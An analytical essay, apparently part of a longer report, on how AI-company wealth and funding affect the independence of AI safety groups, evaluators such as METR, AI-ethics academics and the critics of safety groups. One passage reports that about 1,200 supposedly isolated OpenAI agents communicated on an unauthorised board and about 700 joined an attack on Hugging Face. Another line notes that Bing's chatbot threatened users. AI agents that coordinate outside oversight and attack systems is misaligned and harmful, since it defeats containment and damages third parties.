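Suppose a safety group spends $20 million a year and gets 60% of it from donors who each give away a fixed fraction of their Anthropic wealth. If p is the share price as a multiple of today's, the group's budget in millions of dollars is

20 × (0.4 + 0.6p)

If the price halves, the budget falls to $14 million and the group has to lay off staff. Stan says independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its value depends on those valuations as a stock option's value depends on the stock price.

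A critical report would rarely do this much damage. One that took 1% off the share price would cost the group $120,000 a year. Offending the donors so badly that they all stopped giving would cost it $12 million a year, a hundred times as much. The group's staff therefore have far more reason to worry about the donors' feelings than about the share price. The exception is a campaign for a law strict enough to halve the company's value. If the campaign succeeded, the group would lose $6 million a year even if every donor approved.

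Pledging money to charity only partly removes a donor's interest in the share price. If a founder has $20 billion in shares and has pledged 80% of them, a 10% fall would cost the founder $400 million personally and the founder's charities $1.6 billion. At $5,000 to save a life from malaria, the rate implied by Steven Pinker's comparison, $1.6 billion would save 320,000 lives. A generous founder could therefore oppose a costly safety law for entirely unselfish reasons. This makes the influence of AI wealth harder to guard against than ordinary greed, because a donor with good intentions has no reason to feel compromised.

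Anthropic's fund strengthens the incentive because charities that expect to benefit from it could gain more than proportionally from the company's growth. According to Anthropic, the board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the listing valuation were the baseline, a 50% rise would increase the fund from $75 billion to as much as $158 billion.

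In 2017, in a footnote about its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy warned that a group which gets most of its money from one funder may become accountable primarily to that funder. The funder then has to choose between giving advice that nobody else balances and leaving the group with essentially no accountability. Open Philanthropy said it was comfortable with the share of OpenAI's income it provided, but less comfortable with its share of other AI safety grantees' income. Wealth held in stock would add another problem, because many separate donors whose wealth is in the same stock would all have less to give at the same time if its price fell.

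### Who pays the evaluators

Independence matters most for evaluators, because regulators and the public rely on their assessments of systems that few outsiders can examine. The three best-known independent evaluators have different sources of income.

METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits, which it needs for its tests. Its largest early gift, about $17 million, came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI and sold her OpenAI shares in 2023 to avoid a conflict with METR's work.

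Redwood Research depends heavily on Coefficient's grants, so it has more reason to please Coefficient than to please AI companies. Apollo Research started with grants from safety donors, including Open Philanthropy, but it also tests models for developers under contract, which gives it the most direct commercial reason to keep AI companies happy.

All three depend on access as well as money. A company can refuse to let an evaluator see its next model, however large the evaluator's endowment. Access also affects what evaluators may publish. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR disclosed this condition and said it had not applied to its other published reports. Readers could therefore give the report less weight, but they could not know what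 METR would have written without the approval requirement.

The terms improved in autumn 2026, when both companies took on embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access). Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

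The companies made a real concession by giving up the veto. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI could have blocked an embarrassing conclusion, while under the new terms a company would have to argue that the conclusion was confidential. But the companies still choose whom to invite and agree on what the evaluators will examine, and a delay may be enough to keep a finding from the public until after a release. Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, though those examiners work for a government agency and a bank cannot dismiss them.

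### The critics' case

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) responds to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. In the letter, the forum said that AI companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman, also the lead author of the paper on industrial distraction, argues that many of the forum's own members would fail this test.

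Bak-Coleman drew a map of connections in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them. His main example is Page Hedley, chief executive of a member organisation called Guidelight, who previously advised OpenAI on policy, held a fellowship at CSET and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity named "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the evaluators.

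Such a map shows connections but not their strength or direction. A former employee who left OpenAI in disgust looks the same on it as one who hopes to return. Moskovitz's Anthropic stake would give a grantee a reason to go easy on Anthropic and, if anything, to be hard on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman expects such replies, including that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. He answers that independence also depends on how the arrangement looks to outsiders, and quotes METR's own conflict-of-interest rule, whose test is whether a reasonable person who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less.

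By that standard he has a good case against evaluators who rely on donors with current stakes in the company they assess. His case against METR is weaker. A reasonable person might still worry about its social ties and its need for access, but the comparison with oil fails for an evaluator that refuses money from the companies it assesses. His other example, nuclear safety, suggests that industry money need not disqualify an evaluator. American nuclear plants pay nearly all the costs of the agency that inspects them, but the fees are compulsory, so the plants cannot withdraw them after a bad inspection.

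Williams (2026) argues more broadly in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. The second complaint is about values and would stand even if no effective altruist had ever owned shares in those companies. Effective altruists have paid for tests, standards and safety laws, but the complaint about entanglement is strongest when applied to stopping the industry, because that would destroy the fortunes that many of the movement's future donors plan to give away.

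*AI Frontiers*, a magazine launched by the Center for AI Safety, published Williams's article on the day of Anthropic's listing. Open Philanthropy had supplied most of the center's early money, so a group that effective altruists helped to build was publishing an attack on effective altruism. Williams could take this as a sign of a split, while a defender could take it as evidence that the grants did not buy loyalty.

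### Acts against a funder's interests

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, signed it although he was a major investor in Anthropic, which would have had to stop too. Musk, once the institute's main donor, also signed, but he was setting up xAI that month and had something to gain if OpenAI paused. By then the institute could fund itself with cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin and did not need AI money, so the letter is poor evidence of how groups that depend on AI money behave.

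The Center for AI Safety took a larger risk in 2024, when its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed and that Anthropic wanted to weaken. The Center's main funder was Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz still held his Anthropic stake personally. However, Open Philanthropy's staff wanted AI regulated, so the Center's support for the bill, at some cost to its donor's investments, is better evidence of the donor's sincerity than of the Center's courage.

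The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also had a conflict of interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security tools and might have gained customers from the bill. He gave up his stake after critics pointed this out. This removed the financial motive, but by then the bill was well advanced and the critics had used his stake to question the center's purpose.

METR depended on OpenAI for access but still published a damaging report in August 2026 on the break-in at Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI admitted METR as an embedded evaluator three months later, so at least in this case METR did not lose its access by publishing. The break-in was already public, though, and OpenAI would have looked worse if it had shut out the investigators.

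None of these groups was funded by Anthropic shares when it acted, so criticism of Anthropic is a more relevant test. There is a good deal of it. On effective altruism's own online forum, writers have accused Anthropic's leaders of abandoning safety commitments and lobbying against strong regulation. In October 2026 someone leaked a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Mowshowitz is widely read among AI safety researchers and is generally warmer towards Anthropic than towards its rivals. But individual writers can be blunter than organisations that have staff to pay.

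### Silence, secrecy and lost grants

People who hold back criticism usually leave no record of it, so the known cases are probably a small and unrepresentative sample. The clearest cases involve contracts. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Barnes said she had signed such an agreement when she left OpenAI, before founding METR, and had assumed it could not forbid true and reasonable statements. OpenAI later dropped the condition and released most former staff from it.

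Under these agreements, AI wealth directly restricted criticism, including by people who went on to work at safety groups. Sincere concern offered little protection against this, because a former employee could be deeply worried about OpenAI and still sign to keep the money, intending to give all of it to AI safety.

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, in November 2024. Because its contract forbade disclosure, it did not say until late December that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this. Epoch apologised and said it should have insisted on being able to tell them. Nothing suggests that the money altered the problems, but readers needed to know about OpenAI's funding and access when comparing its scores with other companies'.

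Donors have also cut off groups that were critical of AI companies. In 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, decided to stop funding several causes, including the rationalist community. This ended its support for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, had criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. He attributed the decision mainly to worries about the donors' reputation, and Moskovitz also cited reputational and other non-financial drawbacks. There is no good evidence that Anthropic's interests played any part. Even so, one donor's change of mind can quickly threaten an institution, as other grantees could see from this case.

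Better evidence should arrive after spring 2027, when Anthropic's staff can give away most of their shares. If AI wealth suppresses opposition, groups that back binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than groups of similar quality that only run tests or do technical research. If even one group funded mainly by Anthropic shares publicly asked a regulator to block an Anthropic release, that would be strong evidence that AI wealth does not suppress opposition.

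### Safeguards and what each leaves undone

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Open Philanthropy's statement about Karnofsky's household let Hoffman and everyone else judge the OpenAI grant. But disclosure leaves the conflict in place, and it works only if it is complete. Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit was unnamed, and Epoch's contract prevented full disclosure. An evaluator could list, next to each report, every donor with a known stake in the company assessed and any right the company had to edit the text.

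Recusal removes a person with a conflict of interest from the decision. Karnofsky's move to a post without authority over grants was a form of this. Recusal works well when only one person has a conflict, but it would work badly at a funder where most senior staff had friends, former colleagues or spouses at Anthropic, because the people left to decide would face the same pressures.

A blind trust hides a donor's investments from the donor. The trustee can sell shares without telling the donor, who then no longer knows which companies to protect. A trust that kept a founder's Anthropic shares would not serve this purpose. Selling the shares soon after the donation would do more to protect an evaluator's independence. If a founder gave an evaluator ten years' budget at once and the evaluator put it into a broad mix of investments, a fall in the company's share price or the founder's displeasure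 could do the evaluator little harm until the money ran out.

Publicly funded organisations do not depend on donors. The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models without needing a grant from anyone who owns a stake in the companies that make them. But it answers to ministers, who may want AI companies to invest in Britain, and a new government can change its priorities or close it. This risk would be smaller if several governments each funded their own institute.

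A pooled levy would make the companies pay without letting them choose their examiners. Each AI company would pay a compulsory fee, perhaps a fixed percentage of revenue, into a common fund, and a public body would assign evaluators and pay them from it. If the companies had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, nearly six times METR's Audacious Project gift. National banks in the United States already fund their supervisor in roughly this way, through compulsory assessments.

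An experiment outside AI supports the idea. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly selected group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much the pool alone contributed. An AI evaluator's work would also be harder to recheck, because judging whether a model might escape control is far harder than measuring smoke.

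A levy would need a law, which the companies' lobbyists would help to shape. Until there is a levy, evaluators have to rely on donors who do not own AI shares. If Berger's forecast is right, those donors will provide a shrinking proportion of the field's funding.

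## Who funds the critics and opponents of safety groups?

If Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares cast doubt on the groups he supported, a grant from Google should cast doubt on a professor who criticises those groups. People tend to apply this argument only to their opponents. In 2017 Google dismissed work by the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit that had criticised it, because Oracle, a rival, had funded the work. Yet Google has denied that it collaborates with universities in order to influence policy.

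### Company money in AI ethics

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) cite that episode in *The Grey Hoodie Project* and count how many academics had taken money from large technology companies. They examined all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Their list of 14 companies included Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. They counted professors as working on ethics if they had published at least one paper between January 2015 and April 2020 on AI's ethics or effects on society.

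The information came mostly from professors' websites, many of which lacked enough detail to determine their funding. The table therefore gives the share among professors whose funding was known, followed by the lowest and highest shares possible given the unknown cases. "Any tie" also counts past work for a company, including internships, and funding a professor received during their own training.

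| Professors | Number | Direct grant or award | Possible range | Any tie | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 52% | 29–73% | 84% | 47–91% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 58% | 36–74% | 88% | 56–93% |
| With an ethics paper | 49 | 58% | 39–71% | 97% | 65–98% |

The 97% figure describes only 33 people and counts a summer internship the same as a large grant. The true shares are probably somewhat lower than those for the known cases, because a single award listed on a website proves a tie, but ruling one out takes a full CV. Professors with an ethics paper were no more likely to have had a direct grant than AI professors in general. The companies seem to have funded AI research broadly, and some of the people they funded then wrote about fairness.

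The same study produced the figure, cited by Gnewuch and Ruas, that 59% of papers on AI's social implications in top journals had an author with company ties. The figure is based on 17 opinion pieces in *Nature* and *Science*, 10 of which had such an author.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare the technology companies with the tobacco industry, as Kayser-Bril and Bak-Coleman later did. In 1954 the cigarette makers promised, in a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, to cooperate with those who protect public health. They set up a research council that by 1986 had spent over $130 million and funded work that led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of that research had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. The council's lawyers rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous, and it funded some studies of whether keeping pet birds causes lung cancer. In a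 1990 trial, the jury saw a list of the universities the council had supported.

Technology companies likewise began paying for ethics centres and conferences when their reputation fell in the late 2010s. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that the comparison with tobacco companies is imperfect. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their intentions, but no such documents exist for most of the technology companies' grants. Abdalla and Abdalla also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the disgust it provokes, because colleagues who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research. That disgust is not evidence about Google, though provoking it may have been an effective way to get computer scientists to listen.

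*The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Rodrigo Ochigame's essay for the news site The Intercept, gives an insider's account of what the money may have bought. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a student researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. Its head, Joichi Ito, used a $27 million fund shared with Harvard to pay for many projects in the new field. Most of the money came from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board. Omidyar also funds The Intercept, as the essay disclosed.

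Ochigame argued that companies promoted "ethical AI" because it led to voluntary principles, or at most to laws requiring technical adjustments, rather than to bans. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition. Microsoft meanwhile lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias. Ochigame added that large firms might prefer such a law to none, since they could pay for compliance specialists more easily than smaller firms could. Andreessen later made the same regulatory capture argument about extinction risk.

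The essay's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In late 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California law that expanded the use of risk-scoring software in deciding whom to jail before trial. Research by Ochigame and three colleagues had led them to conclude that courts should not use the software at all, but the draft listed minimum requirements for using it responsibly. Ito, who kept the Media Lab in the partnership, privately complained that its staff "water down stuff we try to say". None of the big member companies sold this software, so they had little direct interest in defending it, although a ban might have set an awkward precedent for facial recognition.

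By 2020 the Partnership on AI had more than 100 member organisations, including Amnesty International and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to VentureBeat. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that such members gave the companies in the partnership credibility. Access Now, a human rights group, left in 2020, saying it had not seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes.

Companies also helped to start some of the research institutes that now criticise them. A Microsoft researcher co-founded the AI Now Institute, and Microsoft, Google and DeepMind provided some of its early funding. Another institute, Data & Society, began with a Microsoft grant. The funding did not make AI Now a reliable ally of the industry, as Amba Kak's attack on the New Delhi summit shows. The Intercept goes too far in calling AI ethics a field "conjured by a corporate lobby" that barely existed before 2017.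 Friedman and Nissenbaum had published their work on biased systems in 1996, and Sweeney had tested Google's advertisements in 2013. Chronology likewise counts against the idea that AI companies invented the fear of extinction.

The deflection argument has also been used against AI ethics. In April 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger said companies were paying for ethics research to create an illusion of action and delay real regulation, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). He called this "ethics washing". Four years later, other critics accused the same industry of using warnings of extinction to distract governments from the subjects those ethicists study. Both accusations could be true, since a company might encourage whichever worry was easiest to satisfy. In that case, the company's encouragement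 would be weak evidence of which worry was better founded.

### The foundations behind work on present harms

Groups working on present harms now depend heavily on foundations. The Ford Foundation's 2023 grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR together totalled about $1 million a year. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a joint five-year programme with $500 million to spend. It covers AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and security, so only part of the money will go to AI ethics as defined here. Even the full amount, averaging $100 million a year, is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026.

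Some of this money also comes from the technology industry. Omidyar's fortune came from eBay, much as Moskovitz's came from Facebook. Mozilla, another member of Humanity AI, has long earned most of its income from a deal that makes Google its browser's default search engine. A critic who counts Coefficient's grants as industry money should count these too.

The objection that a few donors decide what a field studies applies here too, though less strongly. A researcher turned down by Ford can apply to nine other members of the coalition, whereas for years an AI safety researcher turned down by Open Philanthropy had few alternatives. But foundations that plan their grants together may come to share blind spots.

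### Undisclosed ties in a call for more evidence

In 2024 seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reported that the article did not disclose that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The other four had co-founded companies that future AI rules might affect, including World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

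This was a serious omission in an article that gave governments political advice. Readers should have been told that some of the people asking for more evidence before regulation had companies that regulation might cost money. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries made similar appeals for decades. Casper and colleagues quote three such statements and ask readers to guess which one came from the debate over AI. A cancer doctor made one of the others to Congress in 1965, when it was considering action on tobacco.

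The ties do not refute the article, however, and Casper and colleagues reported none for twelve of its seventeen authors. Their better objection is that governments may wait indefinitely if they wait for evidence that only companies can supply. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Casper and colleagues therefore want rules that produce evidence, and list 15 aims for them. This argument does not depend on where the article's authors worked or on Casper's own funding, which has included a doctoral fellowship from the Future of Life Institute.

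### The campaign against safety groups

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before he would have owned his first shares in the company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told the site that he therefore no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Within days, many accounts on X were describing people who warn about AI as part of a paid campaign.

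*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that opposes online censorship, is one of the longer versions of this charge. It describes a loop in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. Parts of this are accurate, since Coefficient has paid for both evaluators and journalism. But the article also objects that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the US government. If company, donor and government money all disqualified an evaluator, hardly anyone could do the job. The group's deeper worry is that unelected experts will decide what AI systems may tell people, which would be worth debating no matter who paid the experts.

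Johnston (2026) examined the funding of AI safety's critics in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in Model Republic. Tyler Johnston founded the publisher, The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that had attacked AI safety. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine were circulating before Coxon resigned, and all rose sharply afterwards.

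Johnston concluded that much of the campaign came from an overlapping group of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives. He named the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the super PAC network Leading the Future and a newer group, Innovation Council Action. He acknowledged that some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. He also acknowledged that many well-funded groups are trying to draw public attention to AI risk.

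Johnston's evidence shows who was vocal, but not that anyone organised them. He found the accounts by searching for the attacks, so the search was bound to return people who made them. Millions of people had read about the resignation, so a sudden rise afterwards would also be expected from commentators acting separately. The *Stanford Review*'s charge of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists has the same weakness.

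Outsiders can learn little about some of these groups, including Innovation Council Action. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found from a company filing that two of the group's three directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the firm David Sacks founded. The third appears to be a consultant who manages Vice President JD Vance's donor relations. Craft said it was not a donor and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The group had promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 elections, but the political committee it set up closed without raising or spending anything. Hashim's employer, Transformer, gets most of its funding from Coefficient, but anyone can look up the filing.

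Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* provided stronger evidence of payment in November. It traced shortened web links that passed through an address used by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays people for each click or sign-up they generate. Over more than a year, more than 80 influencers posted such links to articles about AI, in at least two dozen campaigns. Most of the articles favoured the industry or attacked "doomers", and only three took a cautious or pro-safety line. Urban Legend declined to comment.

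A tracked link is better evidence than a shared opinion because somebody had to set it up, but it usually doesn't reveal the client. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. For most of the others, readers have to infer the client from whom the article helped. A common theme was that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke", so one part of the industry may have been paying for attacks on another.

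Supporters of regulation have also used paid posts. Bensinger and Thompson (2026), in *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, mention a campaign that paid ordinary people to call for tighter rules on AI. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, noted that by October safety PACs had become "a major funding force" while Leading the Future reported no new donations for the quarter.

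The Midas Project seeks money from AI safety donors, which gives it a reason to find that their opponents are corrupt. In an early appeal on Manifund, a website where these donors look for projects, Johnston wrote that the group had begun work with less than $25,000 and some volunteers, and that he was its only full-time employee. That sum is tiny beside the industry's political spending. Johnston also had a personal grievance, because OpenAI had used a court case to demand his organisation's records.

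### OpenAI's subpoenas

A man brought legal papers from OpenAI to Johnston's home on 19 August 2025, as Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company received subpoenas that year, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). All the subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk, who was suing the company over its move away from its nonprofit origins.

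OpenAI suspected that Musk or other competitors were behind its critics. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, had taken Musk's side early in the case. The Decoder reported that the company wanted to know about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. Kwon said that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. The same week, Sacks made separate accusations against safety advocates. In Zeff's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025), safety groups called both men's claims an attempt to intimidate critics.

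Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, replied that Musk did not fund the group and had never spoken to it. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin conceded that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had asked only about funders and contacts with Musk. But OpenAI had also demanded his private communications about SB 53, the California safety bill that Encode supported. The Midas Project said it had never taken Musk's money either, and had criticised his company xAI so harshly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

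The request about Musk's money was reasonable. He was OpenAI's opponent in court and owned a rival company, and a judge might want to know if he was paying for apparently independent support. Communications about a state bill were much less relevant to that question. OpenAI was lobbying Governor Newsom over SB 53 in the same month that it served Johnston, so it could have learned a good deal about its opponents' plans from the documents. Kwon said the company had not opposed the bill and had only suggested ways to align it with other standards.

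The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. But Johnston said insurers refused to cover The Midas Project after reading news of the subpoenas, and suggested that making a group uninsurable could constrain its speech as effectively as intimidation. Answering a broad demand for documents is also a burden for a group with one employee, even if there is nothing to find.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that OpenAI's foundation announced the grants in December 2025. They went to 208 organisations, an average of about $195,000 each, for work such as training young people for technology jobs and supporting veterans' mental health. Nonprofit leaders still told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that they were uneasy about the foundation, partly because of the subpoenas. The foundation's board largely overlaps with the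 company's, so a nonprofit could reasonably wonder whether it would lose a grant by criticising OpenAI, even if nobody at the foundation ever said so.

### When every side has taken company money

Microsoft has funded AI Now, university researchers who study fairness, and the Partnership on AI. OpenAI's president has paid for campaigns against safety laws, while the OpenAI Foundation funds safety research. Anthropic gives to groups that want stricter rules, and investors in other AI companies give to groups that want lighter ones. Knowing that a group has industry funding therefore does little to show whether its view of AI is right.

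Funding matters more when the recipient depends on it. A professor who once had a Google fellowship has little to lose by annoying Google, whereas a lobbying group might close if its main investor left. It also matters whether the funder wanted the conclusion that the recipient reached. Gebru's study of facial analysis software embarrassed Microsoft, her own employer, while an investor's grant to a group that opposes regulation pays for a position the investor already wanted. Readers can assess both factors for Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, which the company announced, but not for Innovation Council Action, whose donors remain unknown.
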